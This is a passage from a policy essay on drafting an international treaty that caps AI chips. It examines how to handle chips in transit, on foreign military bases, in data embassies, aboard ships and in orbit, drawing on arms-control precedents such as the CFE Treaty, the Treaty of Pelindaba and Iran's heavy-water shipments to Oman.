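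The meaning of "port call" also proved easy to stretch. The US Navy used Yokosuka as the home port of the carrier USS Midway, which was equipped for nuclear weapons, from 1973 to 1991. It is hard to describe a ship's visits to its own home port over 18 years as transit.

Defenders of the arrangement argue that it let Japan keep the protection of the American nuclear arsenal when the Japanese public would not have accepted the weapons openly. They may well be right about the politics of the 1960s. But the principle lost much of its value as a limit, because neither the public nor a neighbouring state could know what it prohibited. The question mattered less in practice after 1991, when the United States withdrew nuclear weapons from its surface ships.

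An agreement on chips could have a similar problem with the words "installed" and "located". A cap on chips "installed" in a country would not cover 50,000 chips in a warehouse beside an empty data centre. Changing the word to "located" would cover them from the moment they crossed the border, but the cap would then also apply to a pallet that spent one night at the airport. The drafters need to choose one of these words, define it in the published text, and write the exemption to fit that definition.

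### Notice before a journey and relief for shipments under way

The earlier version of the MIRI draft, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, requires that inspectors from the international agency have the opportunity to watch any move of AI chips, in addition to the 14 days' notice. For moves between countries, both governments also agree on routing, custody and receipt with the agency. In an emergency, a party may move the chips first, report as soon as it can, and let inspectors check afterwards. The agency can demand records of who held the chips at each stage, and it tracks new chips from the factory until they are installed. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies make the chips.

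These are strong rules, but they have some gaps that a drafter could close fairly easily:

- The transfer rule sets no maximum length for a journey. A shipment could leave on the notified day and spend six months in a customs warehouse, and only the agreed routing would show that something was wrong.
- A pallet of 24 H100s is large enough to be a covered cluster, which has to be in a declared facility. A lorry carrying that pallet would therefore be in breach, unless the transfer rule creates an exemption by implication. It would be safer to write one.
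- The rule for international journeys assumes a sending party and a receiving party. A consignment between two non-parties that changes planes in a party's airport has neither. States have faced this problem with other weapons, for example when the United States moved cluster munitions through Germany, which has banned them.
- There is no minimum quantity. If 5% of the chips in a data centre of 100,000 needed replacing each year, its operator would be sending away about 14 chips a day, each with 14 days' notice and a possible visit from inspectors.

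Article X of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* offers a model for the last problem. It let a state remove stored equipment for maintenance without notice, up to a limit in each category of ten items per site or 10% of the site's stock, whichever was less. A chip agreement could waive notice for individual repairs and require a monthly list of serial numbers instead.

US export rules have used several kinds of notice. The AI Diffusion Rule's 60 days for moves between countries would have given an agency long enough to object, but would have been awkward for a company that wanted to move quickly to a site with spare electricity. For small orders, BIS wanted advance notice of any shipment with an aggregate TPP of 3.2 million, or about 200 H100e. Such thresholds quickly become outdated as hardware improves. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026),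 one rack of Nvidia's GB200 system scores about 2.6 million, which would have been below the threshold. One rack of the later GB300 system scores about 3.9 million, which would have exceeded it.

Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier must report any transaction in which an American-headquartered recipient receives chips without a licence in Malaysia, Singapore or three other countries that BIS considers prone to diversion. The report is due by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, it must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the quantity, the total processing performance (TPP) and the date. These reports should help an investigator reconstruct the details of a missing shipment, but they arrive too late to monitor shipments as they happen.

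The same rule contains a savings clause, which exempts people who acted under the old law. Shipments already en route when the rule was published may proceed under the previous rules if they are completed within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule took effect on publication on 19 November, so exempt shipments must arrive by 19 December 2026.

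The savings clause differs from the draft treaty's 14-day rule in purpose as well as length. The 14-day rule would apply to every journey for as long as the agreement lasted, while the savings clause applies once and no new shipment can qualify. A treaty would need both kinds of provision, because some chips would already be in transit when it entered into force, shipped before there was an agency to notify.

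A savings clause also has to define when a shipment is under way. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) describes an earlier US chip rule that required the items to be on the dock for loading, on a lighter (a barge that takes cargo out to a ship), aboard the exporting carrier, or on their way to the port of export. They also had to be moving under "actual orders", so a seller could not beat the deadline by sending chips to a warehouse and looking for a customer later. Sellers can still rush shipments out if they learn of a rule early. BIS released the November rule three days before it was published, which gave anyone with packed crates a little time to get them moving. Treaty negotiations take months and leak, so a treaty should set its cut-off at an earlier date, such as the day the parties announce the talks.

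### How much stock an exemption can shelter

The number of chips that a transit exemption can keep outside a limit at any one time depends on how many are shipped and how long each may travel:

sheltered stock = yearly shipments × days allowed ÷ 365

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world. If that number doubles each year, about 10 million of them shipped in the past twelve months, or about 27,400 a day. If every journey may take seven days, about 192,000 chips can be in transit at once. This estimate is rough, because the annual figure could be several million higher or lower, and the number in transit would change in proportion.

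| Days allowed | Chips sheltered worldwide | Share of all 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 192,000 | 0.9% |
| 14 | 384,000 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 822,000 | 4.1% |
| 90 | 2,466,000 | 12.2% |

These figures are maximums for a steady flow in which each chip travels once and uses all its allowed time. Most AI servers go by air and need only a few days, so the stock actually in transit is probably closer to the first row. The difference between the first and third rows is the slack someone could abuse under a 30-day clause.

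The figures would be higher if the clock restarted with each trip. A chip that went to an assembly plant and then to a data centre could use the allowance twice, and a 30-day clause would exempt 1.6 million chips. The CFE treaty avoids this by using a running total. Bursts of shipments would also raise the figures. A country that imports a million chips evenly over the year can have about 82,000 in transit under a 30-day clause, but about 330,000 if they all arrive in one quarter. A cap on the quantity in transit at any one time, like the limit of 459 tanks, would deal with bursts better than a shorter clock. The cap should be in H100e, because an Nvidia B300 has about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100.

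The formula would overstate how many chips the November savings clause can exempt, because the clause covers only shipments that were under way on one day. If journeys took five days on average, about 137,000 chips would have been in transit worldwide that day, and only some of those were going to buyers the new rule affects. The 30 days determine how late the covered shipments may arrive.

A drafter can also avoid most of the problem by exempting chips in transit from the location rule but not from the count, as New START did with mobile launchers. The chips would stay in the sender's total until the receiving state confirmed their arrival by serial number. All stock would then remain under the cap, and the table would show only how many chips may legitimately be away from inspected sites.

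### Storage, diversion and chips that run on the way

Even 800,000 chips in transit would be harmless while they stayed in their crates, because chips can't compute without power and cooling. By contrast, the crew of a visiting warship could launch a missile from the harbour. A short journey by crated hardware is therefore one of the safer things an AI agreement could exempt. The exemption becomes dangerous if the hardware stays in transit indefinitely, ends up in the wrong place, or was never really in transit.

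A state could use a generous transit exemption to stockpile computing hardware in a warehouse near a building that already has electricity and cooling. Installation can be quick. In 2024 the AI company xAI began training at its Memphis data centre 19 days after the first rack arrived, so a rival with 14 days' notice might have only a few weeks to react.

Article X of the CFE treaty counted reserves separately. Each alliance could have at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units, and the rest had to be in designated storage. The owner declared the coordinates and contents of each site, which had a fence at least 1.5 metres high and no more than three gates. Apart from a small allowance for maintenance, the owner had to give 42 days' notice before taking equipment out, and return it within 42 days unless it was going for industrial rebuilding. Chips that stop for longer than the transit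 clause allows could go onto a similar storage register. They would still count towards the cap, and the notice period would give other parties time to ask why a state wanted to take them out.

Diversion is more likely than a secret national reserve, because a single dishonest distributor can carry it out. The sender believes the chips have left, the recipient on paper may be a shell company, and an exemption gives both an excuse for not knowing where they are. Notice of departure doesn't help much unless somebody also confirms arrival. The MIRI draft's requirement to agree on receipt is therefore more useful than its 14-day provision, and it would be more useful still if a missed arrival date automatically triggered an inspection.

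The third danger is hardware that works while it travels. Companies already sell data centres built into shipping containers, and a ship could carry several and supply their power. Suppose a container held four GB300 racks, which together have about 980 H100e. They would need about 12 days at full rated speed, or 24 days at half speed, to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. A 30-day exemption that did not mention use would be long enough for a banned run inside a single container.

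The remedy is to define chips as in transit only while they are disconnected from electricity and networks, under seals that an inspector can check on arrival. The sender of a containerised data centre might also have to ship its power equipment separately. Anything that operates on the way would count as a data centre at its current location, with the duties that apply there.

### Data and model weights

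Training also needs data and produces weights, the adjusted numbers that make up a finished model. Both are far easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. A 60-terabyte training set would take about 13 hours over the same connection. A company that doesn't trust the network can carry the drives in a suitcase, as Chinese engineers did when they flew data to Malaysia.

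A limit on where hardware is located does not stop a company from training a model abroad. Even if customs officers checked every crate at the border, the company could send its data to a country with spare capacity, train the model there and copy the weights home. It would then need chips at home to run the model, but small, scattered groups of them would be enough.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule introduced a separate US export control on the weights of the most advanced models, and that the November rule removed it. States that wanted to control where a model may run would need a separate rule on weights, and port inspectors could do very little to enforce it.

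## Overseas bases, data embassies, ships and satellites

The exemption for a chip in transit ends when the chip arrives. Other hardware stays for decades at a site that one state controls on another state's land, and a chip aboard a ship or satellite may spend its working life outside any state's territory. A limit that refers only to territory counts chips on a foreign base against the host state, whose government may be unable to inspect the base, and does not cover chips on the high seas or in orbit.

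### What a base agreement changes

A foreign military base remains the host state's territory. The Bundestag's research service says that allied bases in Germany are not extraterritorial and that Germany has only made the land available for use. A base agreement usually gives the visiting force the power to run and guard the site, discipline its own troops and decide who may enter.

A state's powers over its overseas base depend on its agreement with the host country. Under the 1903 lease of Guantánamo Bay, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control". If a compute treaty assigned chips by territory, those at Guantánamo would count towards Cuba's total, even though no Cuban official could go in and count them. They would count towards the American total if the treaty used jurisdiction instead. New START avoided this problem by banning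 the parties from basing strategic weapons abroad.

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement concerning the Chagos Archipelago including Diego Garcia* (2025) is an unusually detailed example. Britain governs Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint British and American base, but Mauritius claims it. The two states signed the agreement on 22 May 2025 but have not brought it into force. Under its terms, Mauritius is sovereign over the whole archipelago and keeps title to the land, but authorises Britain to exercise Mauritius's rights on Diego Garcia for 99 years, with a possible extension of 40 years.

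Annex 1 lets Britain control the storage of all goods on the base, including weapons, and the access of people and goods. Britain also authorises the installation and operation of communication and electronic systems there. The British defence secretary described this as "control of all communication and electronic systems" (quoted in Library of Congress, 2025).

Those words would cover a data centre. Britain must tell Mauritius promptly about any armed attack on a third state that comes directly from the base, and must give notice when it admits ships or aircraft from countries other than Britain and the United States. The annex's rules for Diego Garcia do not similarly require Britain to report new equipment. On the other islands, however, Britain must tell Mauritius where its equipment is before sending anyone to maintain it. A drafter who wants a host state to be able to declare the chips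 on a foreign base could adapt that rule.

Under the agreement, Mauritius keeps the right to regulate businesses on Diego Garcia that are unrelated to the base, including electronic communications services. A company that ran military work on half its chips and rented out the other half would be hard to classify, and the agreement has no rule for dividing such a site.

### The nuclear-free zone around Diego Garcia

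The sovereignty dispute over Diego Garcia has already made it uncertain where one location limit applies. *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in Force* (Sand, 2009) describes how negotiators handled the dispute in the Treaty of Pelindaba, which opened for signature in 1996 and entered into force in 2009. Each party must prohibit the stationing of nuclear explosive devices in its territory but may allow visits and transit. The treaty's map includes Diego Garcia, but a footnote added at Britain's request states that the territory "appears without prejudice to the question of sovereignty".

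Britain and France had wanted a note saying the disputed area was outside the zone, but the drafting meeting rejected this in 1995. The African negotiators intended the zone to include the islands regardless of who owned them. Britain still took the footnote to mean that it had no obligations there. When it signed the treaty's protocols for nuclear powers in 1996, it said that it had no doubt about its sovereignty and did not accept that the territory could be included without its consent.

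The United States made a different argument for the same result. It argued that Britain was not eligible to join the treaty, so the treaty did not apply to what Britain, the United States or any other non-party did on the island. American forces there did not have to change anything. The other nuclear powers signed the protocols in April 1996, but Russia did not sign until November because it wanted the island's status clarified, according to NTI.

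The British argument depends on British sovereignty, which the 2025 agreement would transfer to Mauritius. Mauritius ratified the Treaty of Pelindaba in 1996, so the base would then be on the territory of a party to the treaty. In *British Indian Ocean Territory & Treaty of Pelindaba*, Lewis (2026) asked a minister in the House of Commons whether the United States could keep nuclear weapons on the island after the transfer, permanently or temporarily.

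The defence minister Coaker (2026) had answered part of this three weeks earlier in a letter to a fellow peer. Britain and Mauritius both consider the agreement compatible with their existing obligations. Coaker cited Article 7(3), under which nothing in the agreement subjects either state to a treaty that it has not joined or that does not apply to the territory. He also repeated Britain's policy of neither confirming nor denying where nuclear weapons are.

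That protects Britain reasonably well, but Mauritius less clearly. Article 7(3) applies only between Britain and Mauritius. Another African party could still complain that Mauritius was allowing what the Treaty of Pelindaba forbids, and that treaty provides for a special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency after a complaint. Neither government had received a complaint by January 2026. Because of the policy of silence, a government that suspected a breach would have little evidence to start from.

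The question is hypothetical for now. President Trump, whose administration had welcomed the agreement, attacked it in January 2026, and the British bill to implement it ran out of time in May. In September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, announced a review and conceded that Britain "can't go ahead without American support" (ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026)). Meeting in Antigua on 4 November, the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year (The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026)). In late November the Mauritian foreign minister told an Indian news agency that without a plan by then, Mauritius would have to choose another course (Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026)).

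The same difficulty would matter more in an agreement on chips, because China claims Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A footnote setting aside sovereignty might get everyone to sign, but each side could then interpret the limit as it liked. The drafters could keep the footnote and add an annex that names each disputed territory and the authority that must declare the chips there, which need not imply that the authority has sovereignty over the territory.

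Diego Garcia also has more than one foreign state in charge. Most of the 2,500 or so people on the base are American, but Britain decides what they may use it for. In 2026 Britain at first refused to let the United States launch attacks on Iran from there, and later allowed only "specific and limited defensive operations". If the US military installed chips on the island, the United States would own and use them, Britain would administer the territory, and Mauritius would be sovereign if the agreement entered into force. A clause that assigned the chips to "the state in control of the base" would cause a dispute between allies over which state that was.

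### American cluster munitions in Germany

Nobody disputes who owns the land under the US bases in Germany. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans shells, rockets and bombs that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. Germany is a party, and by 2015 it had destroyed its own stock of about 574,000 cluster munitions. The United States is not a party, and it kept cluster munitions at those bases.

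The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by campaigners against the weapons. Some of the artillery shells sent came from the US Army's depot at Miesau, in south-western Germany, and crossed Germany and Poland. German public television revealed the route in July 2024.

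The German government has never clearly defended foreign stockpiles in public. In a reply published by the Bundestag, it said it fully complies with the convention, and it listed storage and direct or indirect transfer among the things the convention forbids. According to The Monitor's country profile, Germany's implementing law prohibits transit, but Germany had not expressed a clear view on whether the ban covers foreign stocks. In July 2023, President Frank-Walter Steinmeier defended Germany's opposition to the weapons but added that it could not stop the United States in the present situation, according to a Bundestag paper.

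Article 3 of the convention obliges each party to destroy the cluster munitions "under its jurisdiction and control". Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that the agreement on US forces in Germany treats American stocks on American bases as outside German jurisdiction and control. On that reading, Germany has no duty to destroy them, even though they are stored on German territory.

Human Rights Watch wants Germany to oppose any transit and to tell the United States to remove the stocks. At least 35 parties regard both transit and foreign stockpiling as prohibited. The convention also forbids parties to assist anyone in a banned activity, and the critics argue that letting a convoy through is assistance. They also have a precedent in the United States' 2010 withdrawal of its cluster munitions from bases in Norway and Britain.

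The two governments also gave different accounts of what Germany knew. The defence minister said he did not know about the storage or the transports, and his ministry said the German armed forces receive only a rough classification of the cargo. A US Army spokesperson told the broadcaster that the German forces receive documentation of the contents. If the American account is right, the information reached a German movement-control office and nobody there compared it with the treaty. A notice requirement achieves very little unless someone in the host government has a duty to make that comparison.

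The critics seem to have the stronger argument about transit, because the convoys left the bases and used German roads, where German law plainly applies. The argument about storage is closer. It depends on whether "jurisdiction and control" means that a state must have both, and the negotiators left room for either reading. An agreement on chips could settle the question by applying the host's duties to "all AI chips in its territory, including at sites that another state or its forces control".

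That wording would still miss companies that arrange transfers between other countries. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine, with Turkish, Bulgarian and American firms involved (Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026)). Bulgaria is a party to the ban, but a territorial rule would cover the Bulgarian firm only if the munitions passed through Bulgaria. To cover the firm in other cases, the ban would have to apply to the firm itself.

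### Radars in Greenland and Britain

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with foreign sites that already existed when the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. The two countries wanted to keep each other from building a nationwide missile defence. Article IX barred them from deploying ABM systems or their components outside their national territory. Large radars were a particular worry because they take years to build and could guide interceptor missiles as well as warn of an attack.

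Article VI therefore barred each party from deploying early-warning radars "in the future" except on the edge of its national territory and facing outward. The United States already had such radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, both far outside its territory, and the words "in the future" exempted them. Neither article specified how far the United States could improve them.

The United States then replaced the old mechanical radars with phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically and can track many more objects at once. Thule's new radar began operating in 1987, and the one at Fylingdales followed in 1992. The Soviet Union objected that these were new radars, which the treaty forbade at those sites. The United States answered that the treaty allowed it to modernise its existing radars. Both readings were plausible, because the treaty allowed modernisation in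 general but the new equipment had very little in common with the old.

The objection was also convenient for Moscow. In 1983 American satellites had found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building it if the United States gave up the work in Greenland and Britain. The Americans refused, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The vague exemption gave the Soviet Union something to trade against the breach for several years, though it did not cause it.

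The United States left the treaty in 2002. Britain and Denmark then agreed to further upgrades that connected the two radars to the American missile defence system, roughly the use the treaty's location rules were meant to prevent. The sites already had the land, power supply and host-state consent that a new radar would have needed.

A chip agreement would also need to exempt some existing foreign data centres, and operators replace chips much faster than armies replace radars. If the operator of an exempt site replaced 10,000 H100s with 10,000 Nvidia B300s, the site's capacity would rise to about 34,000 H100e with no extra chips or new buildings. The exemption should therefore record the site's H100e and maximum electrical power on the day of signature, and apply the ordinary rules to anything above those figures.

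Base agreements change. On 22 September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland amended the 1951 agreement on American forces in Greenland. According to allAfrica's *S'inspirer du Groenland, une fausse bonne idée*, the amended text gives the United States more scope to build military installations, has no expiry date and would still apply if Greenland became independent. If a chip agreement exempted "existing bases" without fixing their size, the exemption would grow with every such amendment, including amendments that the chip agreement's other parties had no part in.

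### Military computing abroad

There is little public evidence about AI chips on foreign bases. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle contracts worth up to $9 billion for cloud computing, from headquarters to units in the field. The contracts show that American forces buy commercial computing for use around the world, but not how many AI chips are at any foreign base. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to build AI data centres on spare land at five bases, all in the United States.

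The clearest reported link between military computing and a foreign site involves a commercial data centre. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Iranian state media justified the attack on the Bahrain site by saying it supported US military and intelligence operations. Iran had an obvious motive to say this, so the claim is weak evidence of what the chips were used for. Still, it suggests that an exemption for "military bases" could miss much of the computing that armed forces use.

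Governments could also use the exemption for chips that have no military purpose. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a base with 30 spare megawatts could run about 21,000 of them. If chips on the base did not count, a government short of allowance could lease the space to a laboratory. Counting them towards the owner's total would remove this incentive, and limiting what outsiders may see would still protect military secrets.

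Governments have reasons other than evasion for wanting a protected site. Brookings points out that a host state may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and that even close allies have different rules from the United States. A host can also gain leverage once another country depends on a data centre that would be expensive to move. Military bases solve the legal part of this problem for armed forces, and data embassies are an attempt to solve it for everyone else.

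### How a data embassy works

Estonia set up the first data embassy under an agreement signed with Luxembourg in June 2017. Large cyberattacks had hit Estonia in 2007, and the government wanted the state's records to survive an attack on the country, or even an occupation. It keeps copies of important databases in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state.

Estonia and Luxembourg first had to agree on a legal status for the room. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 gives diplomatic premises strong protection, but EnterpriseAM, a business news service, says it is uncertain whether the convention would apply to a data centre. The two governments wrote a separate treaty that gives the room similar protection.

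Luxembourg then supplied the rented space, electricity and connections, and Estonia put its systems there. The premises are inviolable, so Luxembourg's police, courts and other officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, and may not search or seize the equipment. Estonia decides who works on its systems. The building is still in Luxembourg, though, so local rules on matters such as construction and electricity still apply.

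Estonia's data embassy is a backup archive that needs storage and ordinary processors, so it hardly matters for a limit on AI chips. Saudi Arabia has proposed the same idea on a different scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, meant to attract foreign governments that want data centres in Saudi Arabia governed by their own law. Any law enacted since then may differ from the draft.

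The draft describes three kinds of hub. A private hub serves only the guest government, whose law applies there under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. An extended hub also operates under such an agreement, but a company runs it and can serve its own customers there. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider hosts customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state, whose courts can issue orders about that data. The guest state has the most practical power over the building in a private hub and the least in a virtual one, where it may have no staff on site.

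If the agreement with the guest ends, the draft allows 120 days to retrieve the data. That is sensible for an archive but a long time for a large cluster. With 20,000 H100e running at half their rated speed, a guest could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 120 days, a hundred times the level above which the MIRI draft bans a training run. Retrieving the data also doesn't settle what happens to the chips. A chip agreement should keep the guest's duties in force until the hardware has left or another state has added it to its own declaration.

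A guest might want this arrangement in order to restrict access to computing power, which is the opposite of Estonia's reason. EnterpriseAM cites a Bloomberg report that the Saudi law could let the United States control computing power in data embassies and keep China from using it to develop military AI. The guest's law would restrict use of the hardware only if the guest could find out who was using the chips and had someone on site who would obey its orders.

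### Whether a data embassy counts for the host or the guest

A data embassy is protected from entry but, like an ordinary embassy, remains part of the host's territory. Under a clause that counts chips "in its territory", the host must therefore include the data embassy's chips in its total. It may be unable to count them accurately, because its officials need the guest's permission to inspect the site. Under an owner rule, the chips count towards the guest if it bought them, but towards the United States if the guest rents them from an American cloud company. Under a user rule, they count towards the guest unless it sublets them.

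The agreement should avoid the cluster munitions convention's phrase "under its jurisdiction and control". If a party had to count only the chips that fit this description, the host could say it had given control to the guest, the guest could say the building was under the host's jurisdiction, and neither would count them. A guest that had not joined the agreement would have no duty to count them anyway, and could operate a large cluster inside a party's territory with that party's protection.

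A simple remedy is to count the chips in a data embassy toward the host's total unless the guest is a party and has accepted them onto its own total in writing. Suppose Saudi Arabia hosts 50,000 H100e for France. If both are parties and France accepts the chips, France counts them and Saudi Arabia lists them with a note. If France has not joined, Saudi Arabia counts them. Saudi Arabia would then have a reason to find out how many chips its guest was installing, and to refuse a guest that would not tell it.

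The host would also have to keep enough legal authority to honour its promise. A party should not be able to sign a data embassy agreement that bars international inspectors and then use that agreement as an excuse for refusing them entry. The clause could require any later grant of inviolability to include an exception for inspectors.

Under the Vienna Convention, host officials may not enter an ordinary embassy without the consent of the head of the mission. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 system has about 246 H100e, some 15 times the threshold for a covered cluster in the MIRI draft, and would fit in a basement with a strong enough power supply. An embassy could not hide a data centre for the largest models, because its electricity use and waste heat would reveal it. But if the threshold is as low as in the MIRI draft, a few racks in an embassy are a realistic violation, and only the sending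 state could declare them.

### Data centres at sea

A ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, that state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. In a foreign port, the ship is also subject to the port state's law. Warships are immune from the jurisdiction of every state but their own, wherever they sail.

A ship's flag often reveals little about who owns or uses it. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, much of it for owners in other countries. If a chip agreement assigned chips on ships to countries by flag alone, an American company could register a floating data centre in Liberia and its chips would be counted as Liberia's. If Liberia had not joined the agreement, the chips would not be counted towards any country.

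A data centre on a barge may not legally be a ship. Within 200 nautical miles of its coast, a state can claim an exclusive economic zone, in which it has jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations used for economic purposes. A vessel that arrives under its own power and then stays moored to the seabed for ten years has some features of both a ship and an installation. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship", so the flag state and the coastal state could each claim or disclaim jurisdiction over the chips.

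Small floating data centres already exist. Nautilus Data Technologies opened one of about 7 megawatts on a barge in Stockton, California, in 2021. In July 2025 the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and the energy company Kinetics announced a plan to convert a ship into a data centre of 20 to 73 megawatts and start operating it in 2027. It would draw power from a ship with a power station on board, from the shore or from other sources.

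At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 73 megawatts would supply about 52,000 chips. A ship with that many chips could train a large model, and it could leave if the coastal state joined an agreement that the ship's owner disliked. It would still need fuel, maintenance and a fast data connection. These are cheaper for a moored vessel with a cable to the shore than for one on the open ocean, which has to get its fuel by tanker and send its data by satellite. Most floating data centres will therefore probably stay in some state's coastal waters for the next few years.

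A clause can cover both cases by referring to AI chips "aboard any vessel or offshore installation, whether or not it is under way". Chips in a host state's ports or territorial sea should count towards that state. On the high seas and in economic zones, chips should count towards the state where the operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters, or towards the flag state if the parent's state is a non-party. Putting the parent's state first gives operators less reason to choose a flag for its lax rules. One gap remains, when the operator and the flag both belong to non-parties. The parties could only narrow it by refusing to sell chips to such ships or to let them use their ports.

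### Data centres in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, so a purely territorial limit never applies to a satellite. The nearest substitute is Article VIII, under which a state retains "jurisdiction and control" over any space object in its registry. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise.

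More than one state may be eligible to register a satellite. Suppose a company in Luxembourg buys a satellite with American chips and has it launched from Florida. The United States is a launching state because the launch took place on its territory, and Luxembourg may be one because its company arranged the launch. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, the launching states jointly decide which of them registers the satellite. The company can later sell the satellite to a buyer in a third country while it is in orbit, and the registry may still name the state that first registered it.

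Companies plan to put far more computing in orbit than they had launched by the end of 2025. In May 2025 a Chinese company, ADA Space, and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 computing satellites with a combined capacity of about five quadrillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, their total processing performance is 40,000, or about 2.5 H100e. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100, and Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

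| Project | Stage | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Barge at Stockton | Opened 2021 | Room for 5,000 |
| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics ship | Planned for 2027 | Room for 14,000 to 52,000 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, 12 satellites | Launched May 2025 | 2.5 |
| Starcloud's first satellite | Launched November 2025 | 1 |

The figures for the barge and the ship are how many H100s their power could supply, not how many have been installed.

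Power accounts for much of the gap. The solar arrays of the International Space Station produce roughly 100 kilowatts, enough to run about 70 H100s at the same 1.4 kilowatts each. A cluster of 20,000 would need 28 megawatts, about 280 times as much, plus radiators to shed the heat. Supporters of orbital computing reply that sunlight there is nearly constant and that no local council can refuse a permit. Orbital computing may become practical if launch costs fall far enough, so an agreement meant to last for decades should not rule it out.

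For satellites, the clause could cover AI chips "aboard any space object that the party has registered, or that its companies own or operate", with the operator's home state again taking priority in the count. The part about owning or operating is needed because registration can lag behind a launch or sale, and because a company could otherwise keep its chips off its own country's total by having a non-party register the satellite.

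Inspectors cannot count chips in orbit, so the chips have to be counted before launch. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for hidden data centres. That approach suits satellites well because they all pass through a launch site, and few countries have one. The operator could submit the chips' serial numbers before the satellite is sealed, and the launching state could refuse to launch without them. The chips would then count towards the operator's total until the satellite re-entered the atmosphere or the parties accepted evidence that it had failed.

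## How arms-control agreements dealt with hosting by third countries

States have used third-country hosting for reactor materials, nuclear bombs, missiles and secret weapons research. Some of these arrangements let a state keep a capability that an agreement restricted, but the shipment of Iran's enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 helped enforce one.

### Iran's heavy water in Oman

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Reactors that use it can run on natural uranium and are well suited to making plutonium for weapons. Iran was building one at Arak in July 2015, when it agreed with six other powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

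The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231*, estimated that Iran needed 130 tonnes of heavy water until a redesigned Arak reactor started up, and 90 tonnes after that. Iran had to make any excess available for export and deliver it to a buyer. The paragraph on heavy water doesn't say what should happen if nobody wants to buy the excess. The rule for enriched uranium was tighter. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg and had to dilute or sell the rest.

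Iran had about 181 tonnes of heavy water and too few buyers. The parties addressed this through the Joint Commission, which oversaw the deal and included Iran. Two days before the limits took effect, the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) required Iran to send everything above 130 tonnes abroad, where it would stay, subject to international verification, until Iran sold it. The decision, a single numbered paragraph, does not mention Oman, settle who would own the heavy water before the sale, or set a deadline for selling it.

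Oman agreed to store heavy water for Iran. Albright and Stricker (2016), of the Institute for Science and International Security, compared the amount inside Iran with the total Iran owned in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal*.

| Date in 2016 | Tonnes in Iran | Tonnes in Iran and unsold abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 130.9 | 180.9 |
| 24 February, after a shipment of 20 tonnes | 110.9 | 180.9 |
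| 9 May | 116.7 | 186.7 |
| 30 August, after a US purchase of 32 tonnes | 126.5 | 164.5 |
| 8 November | 130.1 | 130.1 to 168.1 |

The range for November depends on whether Russia had already taken the 38 tonnes it bought. Iran had also shipped 50 tonnes around the time the deal took effect in January, and it sent another 11 tonnes in November, bringing the total to 81. On 9 May Iran was 13 tonnes under the limit counting by territory and 57 tonnes over it counting by owner.

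This freed up space in Iran, so the Arak plant could keep producing. It made 19.8 tonnes between 17 February and 8 November, or about 27 tonnes a year, although international inspectors had put its capacity at 16 tonnes a year. Albright and Stricker estimate that without Oman, Iran would have had to halt production or dilute 70 to 75 tonnes of heavy water with ordinary water, which is easy and safe to do.

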